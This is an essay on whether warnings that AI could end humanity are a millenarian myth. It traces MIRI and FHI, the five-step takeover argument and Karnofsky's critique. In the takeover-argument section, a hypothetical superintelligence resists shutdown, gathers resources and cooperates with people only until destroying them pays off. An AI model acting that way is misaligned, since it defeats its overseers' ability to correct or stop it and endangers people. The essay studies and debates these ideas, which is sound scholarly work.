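# The critique of singularitarianism as a doomsday mythology, and the part played by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute

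## The claim that AI could end humanity, and the charge that it is a myth

Singularitarianism is the belief that machines smarter than people will one day drive change too fast for people to predict or control, and that people should act now to make that change go well. Singularitarians call the turning point the technological singularity. From about 2000, some of them warned that it could end in catastrophe, and they count advanced AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Scholars of religion, philosophers, journalists and many AI researchers have answered that the warning is an old story about the end of the world, retold with computers, mostly by a few organisations.

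Critics most often name the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, a name it kept until 2013. FHI was a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom led from 2005 until it closed in 2024.

### The takeover argument

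Writers have put the case for an AI takeover in many ways, but most versions come down to five steps.

1. Machines can become more intelligent than any human being.
2. Once machines are good at designing machines, they may improve themselves quickly.
3. Greater intelligence does not bring human values with it.
4. Almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to gather resources and to avoid shutdown.
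5. So a misaligned superintelligence could destroy humanity.

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, and it is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its makers or users want. Much of the standard wording comes from "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter Yudkowsky drafted (Yudkowsky 2006) and later contributed to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008), which Bostrom co-edited. Bostrom (2012) gave steps 3 and 4 their names and exact form in *The Superintelligent Will*, two years before his book *Superintelligence* brought them to a wide readership.

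For step 1, Yudkowsky argues that people picture intelligence on too narrow a scale. They compare Einstein with an average person, when they should compare humans with mice. On the range from amoeba to human, the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny, and he sees no reason for the range to stop at humans. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that in three days AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to beating any human at it. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the example shows how fast a machine can surpass people at one task, and applying it to every task is an extrapolation.

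François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected that extrapolation in 2017. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (Crockford, 2021), an entry in a scholarly dictionary of apocalyptic movements, summarises his argument that general intelligence does not exist, because human problem-solving depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and a program that plays Go can do nothing else. The remark about Go described the systems of its day. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) cites reasoning models that outdid earlier systems at coding, mathematics and science alike, so this part of the objection is now much weaker. Chollet's other point, about diminishing returns, concerns step 2 and has held up better.

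Step 2 comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The later worry is that this condition might not be met, but Good was hopeful, and the paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

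The word "singularity" has a separate history. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, tied the word to Good's idea. He thought that without superhuman minds there would be only a glut of technical riches. According to Crockford, Vinge expected such minds within about thirty years, and no later than 2030. Vinge also quoted Good's forecast that somebody would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which nobody did.

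Chollet argues against a runaway explosion by citing bottlenecks, adversaries who push back, and diminishing returns on effort. He expects roughly linear progress, as in science at large. A toy equation can express the disagreement precisely: $dI/dt = cI^k$, where $I$ is a system's capability and $c$ is a positive constant. If $k$ is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite in finite time; if $k$ equals 1, growth is exponential; if $k$ is 0, growth is linear, as Chollet expects. Nobody has measured $k$. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that the rival camps formalise their return-on-investment curves so that each could say which curves past observations had already ruled out.

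The conclusion can still hold without step 2, but the argument for it is weaker. Amadori and colleagues describe scenarios in which people gradually hand control to AI systems as those systems replace them in the economy and in politics. A slow loss of control leaves more time to notice and correct it, which is why those who give the highest odds of disaster tend to expect it to happen quickly.

Yudkowsky himself acknowledges that power alone gives no reason to expect disaster. In his example, a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it does not follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He lists "AI could wipe out humanity, therefore we should not build it" as an instance of the same fallacy, since it moves from what a machine could do to what it would do. Steps 3 and 4 are meant to supply the motive.

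Bostrom calls step 3 the orthogonality thesis. He holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any ultimate goal, so even a very intelligent machine might want only to calculate the decimals of pi. One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom answers that by intelligence he means only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and that an agent could have all of it and still be unable to grasp moral facts or be moved by them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who plans well but doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational, but Bostrom's argument requires only that such a man could be intelligent in this narrower sense.

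This thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which ones engineers will build. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to install. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), an essay on the later book, also notes that Bostrom supposes only that a programmer *could* give a superintelligence stable final goals that override everything else, a possibility he relies on when he answers critics.

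Step 4 is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably adopt them. Bostrom discusses survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, better technology and more resources. The pi machine cannot calculate after someone has switched it off, and it calculates more digits with more hardware. Modest goals do not guarantee safety. A machine whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32, if it could get them without sacrificing anything and had no better use for them. None of this requires malice. *But why would the AI kill us?* repeats Yudkowsky's line that the AI does not hate you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Bostrom qualifies the thesis by saying that endless expansion may not be worthwhile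 for an agent that has equally powerful rivals or lacks easy ways to turn raw matter into something useful.

From these premises he concludes that a pi-calculating superintelligence would cooperate with people while cooperation yielded more digits, and would turn on them once destroying them yielded more. He says that this "indicates a danger". MIRI now makes a stronger claim, that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". The five steps do not establish this without a further claim, which MIRI lists separately, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Thought experiments about paperclips cannot settle that further claim, because it is about how engineers train AI systems.

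People who reject the conclusion dispute different steps of the argument. In the taxonomy of Amadori and colleagues, adherents of the "dominance doctrine" accept rapid progress and overwhelming power but expect the builders to stay in control, so they see the danger as one state or company ruling the rest. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the world order or ending the species. Only adherents of the "extinction doctrine" accept all five steps.

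### What the critics mean by millenarian and apocalyptic

Millenarianism is the belief that a sudden change will replace the present order with a perfected one. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. Apocalypticism is the belief that history is near a decisive end, which may bring destruction, salvation or both.

Crockford groups the two as technological millenarianism, the belief that new technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race. She likens the hopeful view, in which people make themselves immortal and prosperous, to postmillennialism, the Christian teaching that people bring about the millennium through gradual work in the present. She classes the fearful view, in which humanity annihilates itself or loses whatever sets it apart from machines, as apocalyptic thinking. She draws here on other scholars, including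 Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies who found that writing about AI draws the same sharp divide between a bad old world and a perfect new one as Jewish and Christian apocalypses.

The sorting fits some people better than others. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who put the singularity at about 2045 and expects the universe itself to become intelligent, is clearly on the hopeful side. Yudkowsky belongs on both sides, since he warns of extinction in the same chapter where he says AI could be a powerful solution to other existential risks. Bostrom is harder to place. Crockford herself notes that he rejects predictions of a singularity and is concerned only with an intelligence explosion.

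Her definition is also very wide. It depends on the form of a belief and not on its truth, so a sober and correct forecast that nuclear weapons would end civilisation would qualify. One of her own examples is the widespread fear that computers which stored the year as two digits would fail at the start of 2000. Very few did. The fear may have been unfounded, or programmers may have repaired a real fault in time, and calling it "apocalyptic" does not help to decide which.

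### Three charges that critics run together

Critics who call the idea that AI could end humanity a doomsday myth can mean that it resembles religious beliefs about the apocalypse, that particular organisations spread it, or that it lacks evidence. They often move between these charges within a paragraph, though each requires a different kind of proof.

A critic who claims that writing about AI resembles doomsday mythology has to compare the texts. Finding catastrophe and urgency in both is not enough, because any warning of a large danger has them. Better evidence would be features that a risk estimate does not need, such as purified bodies, a transformation that nobody can avert, or a division of mankind into the saved and the lost, if they appeared more often in writing about AI than in writing about, say, pandemics. Much of the popular criticism is looser than this. In Scientific American's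 *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, John Horgan introduces Yudkowsky by pairing him with the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as smart people with beliefs Horgan finds preposterous. The pairing conveys Horgan's opinion of Yudkowsky's belief but does not address any of the five steps.

The allegation that a few organisations spread the belief is a historical claim, which needs evidence from dates, grants, citations and recruits. The institutes did not invent the idea, since Good and Vinge wrote before either existed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces its subject to Good and gives the Singularity Institute the task of reducing the risk. There is some evidence for a milder version of the allegation. Yudkowsky thanked Bostrom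 for comments on the draft of his chapter, Bostrom published the chapter in a book he co-edited, and four years later Bostrom quoted a long passage of it in his paper on orthogonality. Friendly specialists in any small field read and cite each other in this way, so the pattern shows only closeness. A critic would still have to explain the later converts. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists, signed a public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A critic would need evidence from their biographies to establish whether they owed that view to the two institutes or reached it from their own work.

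Only the complaint about evidence bears on whether the claim is true. It succeeds if someone refutes a premise or shows that the claim's defenders would accept no observation as evidence against it. Crockford reports that critics call futurists' predictions speculative and unfalsifiable. Good's missed forecast shows that some were falsifiable, but a missed forecast settles little, because a believer can change the date and keep the argument.

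The charges are independent of one another. An astronomer's warning of an asteroid impact might read like the Book of Revelation and reach the public through a single observatory, and still be correct.

### Judging a belief by its origin

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. Someone commits it by arguing that the idea is false because it began among science-fiction readers who wanted to live for ever, or that it is true because it came out of Oxford.

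Yudkowsky himself criticizes a belief by looking at where it came from. He recalls pulp magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist, he says, never reasoned about what insects desire and instead projected his own taste. If that projection is the real cause of the belief that the insect would desire the woman, clever reasons added afterwards do not justify it. A critic of the takeover argument may say the same about a picture of doom that someone first absorbed from religion or film and only later defended with arguments. Such criticism does not show that a belief is false, but it can leave a person without justification for holding it until somebody supplies reasons that do not depend on the original picture.

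How much this matters depends on whether outsiders can check the claim. Other observatories can measure the asteroid's orbit. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can estimate the risk from AI using actuarial statistics or a precise, confirmed model, and when he wrote in 2006 he could find no earlier major works on the subject to cite. He thought this made the danger more worrying, because bias has more influence when information is sparse. The difficulty remains even though eminent scientists have since joined the debate. MIRI quotes Hinton as saying that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years would be a reasonable number, and also as saying, in April 2024, that he actually thinks the risk is more than 50%. Both figures are expert judgements that an outsider cannot reproduce.

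An outsider in that position treats the warning as testimony, and its value as evidence depends on how much more likely the expert would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose she starts at 5% and thinks the warning is eight times more likely if the danger is real. Her estimate then rises to about 30%. If she later learns that the expert's temperament, friends or livelihood would have produced the same warning in either case, the ratio falls to 1 and her estimate returns to 5%, not to zero. Such influences can remove a warning's value as evidence, but they are hardly ever evidence that the warning is false. The same discount applies to reassurance from people who would have offered it whatever the facts.

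A reader who can examine the premises directly needs no testimony. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), a sceptic, did this when Yudkowsky asked him which statements he denied in a list much like the five steps, and he answered point by point. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but he found the rest of the wording under the orthogonality thesis so full of jargon that he did not know whether he agreed with it. A reader who gets stuck at the same place can either learn the vocabulary or decide whom to trust, and it is easier to decide whom to trust after learning who coined the vocabulary and what they wanted when they did.

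## 1991 to 2013: The Singularity Institute turns from hastening the singularity to warning of it

The word "singularitarian" came from people who looked forward to the singularity. Mark Plus coined it in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept. He belonged to the Extropians, a libertarian circle of transhumanists (people who want technology to carry humanity past its biological limits) who argued about the future on email lists. Yudkowsky also wrote to those lists, and on New Year's Day 2000 he announced a strategy there for reaching the singularity, with 2010 as the target date. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed starting an AI industry by developing AI as open-source software.

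Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) that he did not intend it as speculation and would spend his life making it real. In July 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the money. Its purpose was to build a self-improving AI soon.

### What Yudkowsky asked of a singularitarian

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) accompanied the Plan and set out what its supporters had in common. Plus had defined a singularitarian as a believer, but the *Principles* required a singularitarian to think that creating greater-than-human intelligence was desirable and to work for it. Yudkowsky graded this work: helping when a chance came along counted for 25%, looking for chances for 50%, and planning and creating them for 80%.

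He also excluded some people who wanted a singularity. A woman who hoped to be the first to upload her mind into a computer, leaving everybody else behind, did not qualify, because a singularitarian must be willing to share whatever fate he expects for the rest of humanity. Another rule excluded mystical accounts of the singularity, which had to be "a natural, non-mystical, technologically triggered event". He explained that doing something by pressing a button is technology, while doing it by chanting a spell is magic. Someone who believed the singularity was Armageddon could still join, but should mention the belief at most once and keep it out of the engineering. He wanted this rule because he expected publicity to bring in "a lot of loonies".

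He had some reason to worry. In October 2000 Elaine Walker, a member of the Extropian list, urged the others to reread an old version of the Extropians' principles, which she had made part of her life and found easy to chant. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, recommended his own Principles to her, looked through them and remarked that they needed revision. One member's chanting is thin evidence about a movement, and Yudkowsky's remark suggests that he did not regard his Principles as scripture.

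Yudkowsky's rule against mysticism covers only how the singularity would come about. A perfected world built by engineers would still fulfil a millenarian hope in Crockford's sense. The more telling signs of apocalyptic writing are only partly present. Under the heading "Apotheosis", Yudkowsky offers a purified existence of endless life and endless growth of mind for every human being, which he calls the true Utopia. But he does not divide mankind into the saved and the lost, because he argues that a force of that size would treat all people alike, whatever they believed. He accepts inevitability only in part. He rejects destiny, yet holds that any species that survives long enough will make a superintelligence, so people can choose only whether it arrives before or after a superweapon. He also says that the Utopia can never be a promise.

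### From haste to Friendly AI

In those years Yudkowsky thought that creating the singularity as fast as possible gave humanity its best chance of survival. He counted 150,000 deaths a day that a superintelligence might stop. He also expected nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, to cause a short war across the whole planet, and wanted AI to come first. He still opposed a ban on nanotechnology because he thought it would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that politicians who regulated nanotechnology would go on to regulate AI. He wrote that even if he somehow knew that every superintelligence would exterminate humanity, creating one might still be a goal that people could share, since dying while creating something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. He was not predicting this outcome, but he recommended thinking about it so that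 it would stop being frightening.

Yudkowsky's change of mind begins in the same document. In the revision of 19 April 2001, he recalls once being sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical and that its ethics would resemble human kindness and love. He still thought it would probably be super-ethical, but he now marked as "unknown" whether people would recognise its ethics as kindness, and he added that the invention of "Friendly AI" had made things more complicated. A Friendly AI is one designed to be good for people. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* sets out to describe the architecture that would produce one, and treats it as an open question whether a machine mind would be helpful or hostile. He no longer assumed that a machine would be benevolent because it was intelligent, but he had not yet concluded that disaster was the normal result.

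The institute reached that conclusion in stages. In 2005 it moved to Silicon Valley and made the risks of AI its main subject, and in 2006 Yudkowsky drafted his chapter on AI and global risk. Karnofsky (2012), a charity evaluator who had read most of what the institute published, wrote that it had come to believe an AI's goals will be "Unfriendly" unless somebody takes great care, because the things humans value are a tiny subset of what is possible.

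A critic may fairly say that Yudkowsky kept his old expectation and merely came to fear what he had once welcomed. He still believed that an all-powerful machine was coming and would transform everything at once, and his remedy was still a machine that his own institute hoped to build. But the new belief also meant rejecting his own earlier work. He had published a target date, argued against every delay and founded an organisation for the sake of speed, and then he decided that speed might kill everyone. People who are only elaborating a wish seldom reach that conclusion. This makes his warning modestly better testimony than the same warning from someone who had always feared machines, but for an outsider it is evidence of his sincerity and says very little about superintelligence.

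### The Singularity Summits

Most outsiders encountered the institute through its conference, the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started at Stanford University in 2006. The institute then held it every year until 2012, in San Francisco, San Jose or New York. Bostrom spoke in the first year, along with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is not viable, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. Later speakers included the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the philosopher David Chalmers, and James Randi, a stage magician who made a career of exposing psychics. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, spoke in 2010. Steven Pinker, later a prominent opponent of the takeover argument, spoke in 2012. Horgan spoke in 2008, the year he called the singularity a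 religious vision rather than a scientific one.

A closed sect would probably not have drawn up such a list. Still, giving critics a platform for a weekend doesn't show that the institute engaged with them during the rest of the year, and Karnofsky thought it gave low priority to engaging people who disagreed with it.

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, the two best-known singularitarians on the platform, disagreed about what the singularity was. Kurzweil derived it from the exponential growth of computing power, a usage Yudkowsky had rejected before the institute existed. In *Re: What is the singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2001) reposted a letter he had sent to the magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, complaining that a columnist had defined the singularity by the rushing pace of change and by graphs of processing power. For him it meant the creation of a mind greater than the human one. The difference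 has practical consequences. If growth in computing power brings the singularity, people mainly have to keep up with it, and good institutions may see them through, but if a new kind of mind brings it, nearly everything depends on what that mind wants. After watching Kurzweil speak at Summits, Karnofsky had the impression that Kurzweil saw safety as a matter of transparency and strong institutions rather than Friendliness. Thiel seemed to think that faster innovation in general was good, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI will be catastrophic by default.

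Critics nevertheless took the optimists and the pessimists for one movement, and the institute had made this easy by putting "singularity" in its own name and its conference's. Kurzweil is on the speakers' lists for all seven Summits, and Yudkowsky is on five. The *San Francisco Chronicle* described the first Summit as a coming-out party for transhumanism. Horgan admits in *Scientific American* that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because of an assumption Horgan had made. Karnofsky suspected that Kurzweil and Thiel supported the institute because of the Summit, or to stir up interest in ambitious technology, rather than because they thought a theory of Friendliness important. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter who did share the institute's worry, told GiveWell (2011) that the Summit was valuable as a place to discuss and spread these ideas.

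The confusion made the criticism somewhat less effective. Showing that Kurzweil's curves will flatten weakens the case for a singularity in 2045, but it does not address the claim that a very capable machine might pursue the wrong goals.

### Karnofsky's assessment

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, in 2007, and people from Yudkowsky's circle began telling Karnofsky about AI risk that year. In GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off such discussion, but that he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. In Karnofsky (2011), he asked the institute's staff to list everything they were doing. The first item was a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of the academic literature on topics such as diet and nutrition.

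On 11 May 2012 he published his full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong, the forum that had grown up around Yudkowsky's writings. The institute's supporters were sure to see it there. GiveWell endorsed the decision not to recommend the institute, but he asked readers to attribute the arguments to him alone.

Karnofsky first objected to the institute's proposed remedy, an AI with provably Friendly goals. He put the chance of a catastrophe above 90% even if the institute built an AI vastly more intelligent than people, had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and had a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check the argument. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who wrote that even after decades of practice, cryptographers often prove a scheme secure and then discover that the proof was wrong or that they had formalised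 the wrong notion of security. Karnofsky added that the programmers might capture their values exactly and find that the values were themselves disastrous, or the AI might have good goals and a false model of the world. He had no tight argument for his figure, but he thought that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and this plan allowed no test. He started from the institute's own premise, that a small error in the goals would be fatal, and concluded that nobody should trust a proof that there were no errors.

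He thought that there was a safer way to build AI, and that the institute had ignored it. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver may take it or not. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. Both a tool and an agent, in his account, begin with the same calculation,

$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A} P(A; D),$$

where $D$ is a fixed set of data, $A$ ranges over possible actions and $P$ is the quantity to maximise. An agent then carries out $A^{*}$. A tool describes $A^{*}$ to the user, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and stops. It has no reason to deceive anybody, because nothing in its instructions tells it to bring about a high value of $P$. Since nearly all existing software works this way or can easily do so, Karnofsky thought that advanced AI would too. He complained that the institute's supporters kept sending him to papers whose authors assumed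 the opposite, among them one by Steve Omohundro that defines an AI as a system with goals. He had also heard the argument that somebody would build an agent anyway, to get ahead of rivals. His answer was that a programmer so reckless would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the sensible precaution was security against such people.

He also objected that the institute's scenario needed many things to be true together. It required a sudden jump to a general intelligence, but he thought specialised programs might first change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. It also required "intelligent" and "Friendly" to be separate properties. He argued that in software they often are not, because programmers judged an assistant such as Siri intelligent only to the extent that it was helpful. He gave a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly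 and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

The two estimates give Friendliness theory less than a one in ten chance of being relevant and, if it is relevant, less than a one in ten chance of working, so the outcome that the institute's donors were paying for had less than a 1% chance. A 1% chance of saving humanity would still be an excellent bargain if the work were otherwise harmless, but Karnofsky thought it might not be. He expected the work most probably to have no effect, but thought that any effect it did have would be to increase the danger, by encouraging people to build agents. He also rejected the argument, common among supporters, that even an infinitesimal chance of success justified a donation, and noted that the institute's leaders rejected it too.

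He also listed the usual doubts about whether powerful AI was near, whether it would be as powerful as the institute supposed, and whether it would attack people or bargain with them. On the last point, he observed that humans would like to be rid of mosquitoes but have not managed it, and might well prefer to trade with them if they could. He said that if these had been the only objections, he would have found the case strong enough to invest in. His position was therefore very different from that of critics who call the danger a myth.

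The institute's record troubled Karnofsky as much as its arguments. It had few impressive endorsements, and the only goals it had set that an outsider could measure were modest ones, such as designing a new website. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were more rational than other people, and when he asked for evidence they referred him to the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality. He had enjoyed the essays, but thought they were no more proof of superior rationality than good essays about basketball would be proof that the writer played well. In 2009 a thief had taken $118,803 from the institute, 22% of its $541,080 budget for that year, and Karnofsky had seen no satisfactory public account of how it happened.

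His complaint about rationality comes closest to the comparison with a sect. He worried that people who think themselves unusually rational will attribute disagreement to their critics' inferiority, and so never re-examine the argument. The institute's response provided a test of this claim about how a group handles criticism.

### The institute answers

Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, read a draft and told Karnofsky that his complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered by the institute in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser conceded more in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote that when he took over and telephoned the institute's advisers, most of them said nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice before. He added that three or four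 people now checked the bank accounts regularly. Yudkowsky wrote there that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. One commenter suggested that if the staff had missed what is in any beginner's guide to running a nonprofit, they might also have missed basics in their disagreements with mainstream AI researchers. Poor bookkeeping is weak evidence of poor mathematics, but the commenter had a fair point about the institute's habits of consulting experts. These public concessions also show that the institute's leaders could accept criticism.

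They conceded much less on the theory. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard and added other difficulties, including that an AI's values might change for the worse as it revised its picture of the world. He concluded that Karnofsky had shown only that the research could reduce the risk without removing it, which the institute had always said. But Karnofsky had made a stronger claim, that the institute's approach was more dangerous than ordinary software development. That claim holds only if tools are a real alternative to agents, so this was the central question in the dispute.

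Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky replied that tools have hidden dangers of their own, and that designing a safe one would take the same specialists. Muehlhauser also pointed to incentives. Even if six careful teams build only tools, a seventh may build an agent because agents are more powerful. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* wrote that a person who follows a machine's long, complicated plan without understanding it has in effect let the machine act. Another, a systems administrator, said that he writes a program to answer a question and, once it answers reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky was right that engineers could separate advice from action, but he underestimated how soon they would want to combine the two. Language models began by answering questions, and developers now also run them as agents.

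Muehlhauser answered the objection that the scenario had too many parts by saying that the institute was not betting on any particular scenario. He said it wanted to train experts in what powerful mathematical systems would do to the things people value, and that such experts would be useful whether progress was sudden or slow. This makes the institute's case less fragile but harder to check, because an organisation that trains experts would suit almost any future. The lack of anything to check was one of Karnofsky's original complaints.

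Muehlhauser said the institute's work was hard partly because its mission "pattern-matches to science fiction and apocalyptic religion".

### A new name, and Karnofsky's change of mind

In December 2012 the institute sold its name, its web domain and the Summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training venture that Kurzweil and other optimists about the singularity had helped to found. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name that emphasised research. Karnofsky talked to Yudkowsky's colleagues again that October. According to notes that Open Philanthropy (2013) published, they were organising technical workshops, and one researcher was developing a probabilistic approach to the foundations of mathematics. Yudkowsky's next task was to write up open problems in Friendly AI, perhaps in a first draft on Facebook.

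In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had been wrong about several things, including AI risk. He had once seen it as "a strange preoccupation" of effective altruists, people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and later gave MIRI millions of dollars. Open Philanthropy now regarded AI risk as an important issue that effective altruists had noticed early.

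Karnofsky explained his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Most importantly, he had assumed in 2012 that such an important subject must have experts who knew of strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to state them. The distinction between tools and agents was his best guess at those counterarguments. Then he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues turned out to be uninterested in the question, or afraid of seeming unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, but Stuart Russell, an eminent AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's goals with human values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher defend his distinction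 between tools and agents. A conference in early 2015 persuaded him that the counterarguments he had imagined did not exist. He concluded that no academic field contained the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

Experts' silence should be discounted, as their testimony is, if they would have kept quiet anyway. Karnofsky therefore lost a reason for disbelief but did not gain proof.

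He had technical reasons as well. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning made it very hard to see how a program reached its answer, which a tool's user needs to know. MIRI had also become better organised. He added that his social circle had changed, and that he now shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI. He judged this a minor factor, though a sceptic would rank it higher. Outsiders cannot check his judgment, but they could check most of the observations he cites, such as the reception of a book.

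He still thought effective altruists gave too little weight to testing their ideas against results, and he acknowledged that his new views might be as flawed as the old ones. He also did not retract his doubt that a theory of Friendliness could be made safe enough to rely on. After 2021, MIRI itself gave up hope of a technical solution in time.

Open Philanthropy's future head recalled that when he skimmed *Superintelligence* before publication, he thought its message was very similar to what MIRI had been arguing for years without much success, but clearer and more careful. The Singularity Institute had worked out much of the argument, but it got a hearing only when an Oxford philosopher made it.

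## 2005 to 2024: The Future of Humanity Institute brings the claim into the university

Bostrom was writing about human extinction before he had an institute at Oxford. In April 2001 he spoke on the subject at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. Soon afterwards, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he invited comments on a longer version, which became the paper that gave the debate its central term.

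### What counts as an existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

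The second half of the definition covers much more than extinction. Bostrom lists four kinds of existential disaster. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In a "crunch", people live on but never become posthuman, his word for beings with far greater powers and longer lives than ours. In a "shriek", posthumans arise, but in a narrow and undesirable form. In a "whimper", the things people value slowly disappear. A peaceful and healthy human race that never advanced beyond the technology of 2002 would therefore have suffered an existential disaster. Only someone who shares the transhumanist hope has much reason to class that with extinction. The takeover argument doesn't depend on this, since a machine that killed everybody would be a disaster by anyone's definition.

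*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom sets the threshold far too high, which puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser class. Bostrom does say that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, but he also writes that even the worst catastrophes so far, including the world wars, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole.

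Bostrom measures risk by what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but he counts the test as an existential risk because nobody yet had good grounds to be certain of that. Any sensible decision-maker reasons this way, but it means that an existential risk, in his sense, can arise entirely from people's ignorance.

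"Badly programmed superintelligence" comes fourth on his list of bangs, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. He refers the reader to Yudkowsky for further analysis, and he thanks Brian Atkins, who had helped found the Singularity Institute. Like Yudkowsky at the time, he wanted superintelligence early, because it would help against the other dangers. He put the chance of an existential disaster from all causes at 25% or more, and called this a subjective opinion.

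Bostrom also anticipates the charge of myth-making in the paper. He dismisses religious doomsday scenarios as too unlikely to list, and in a footnote he gives an extremely small chance to a conventional war in which robots exterminate humanity, an idea he calls common in the mass media. He warns of a "good-story bias", which leads people to overrate futures that make good films. But correcting for that bias favours his own subject, since sudden extinction without heroes makes a dull film and he concludes that people probably underrate it.

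### The arithmetic of small reductions

In 2002 Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb: maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. The best-known figures for it came later, from Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century. That makes $10^{16}$ future lives, without any space travel or minds running on computers. Now suppose that somebody lowers the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, which is $10^{-8}$:

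$$10^{-8} \times 10^{16} = 10^{8}.$$

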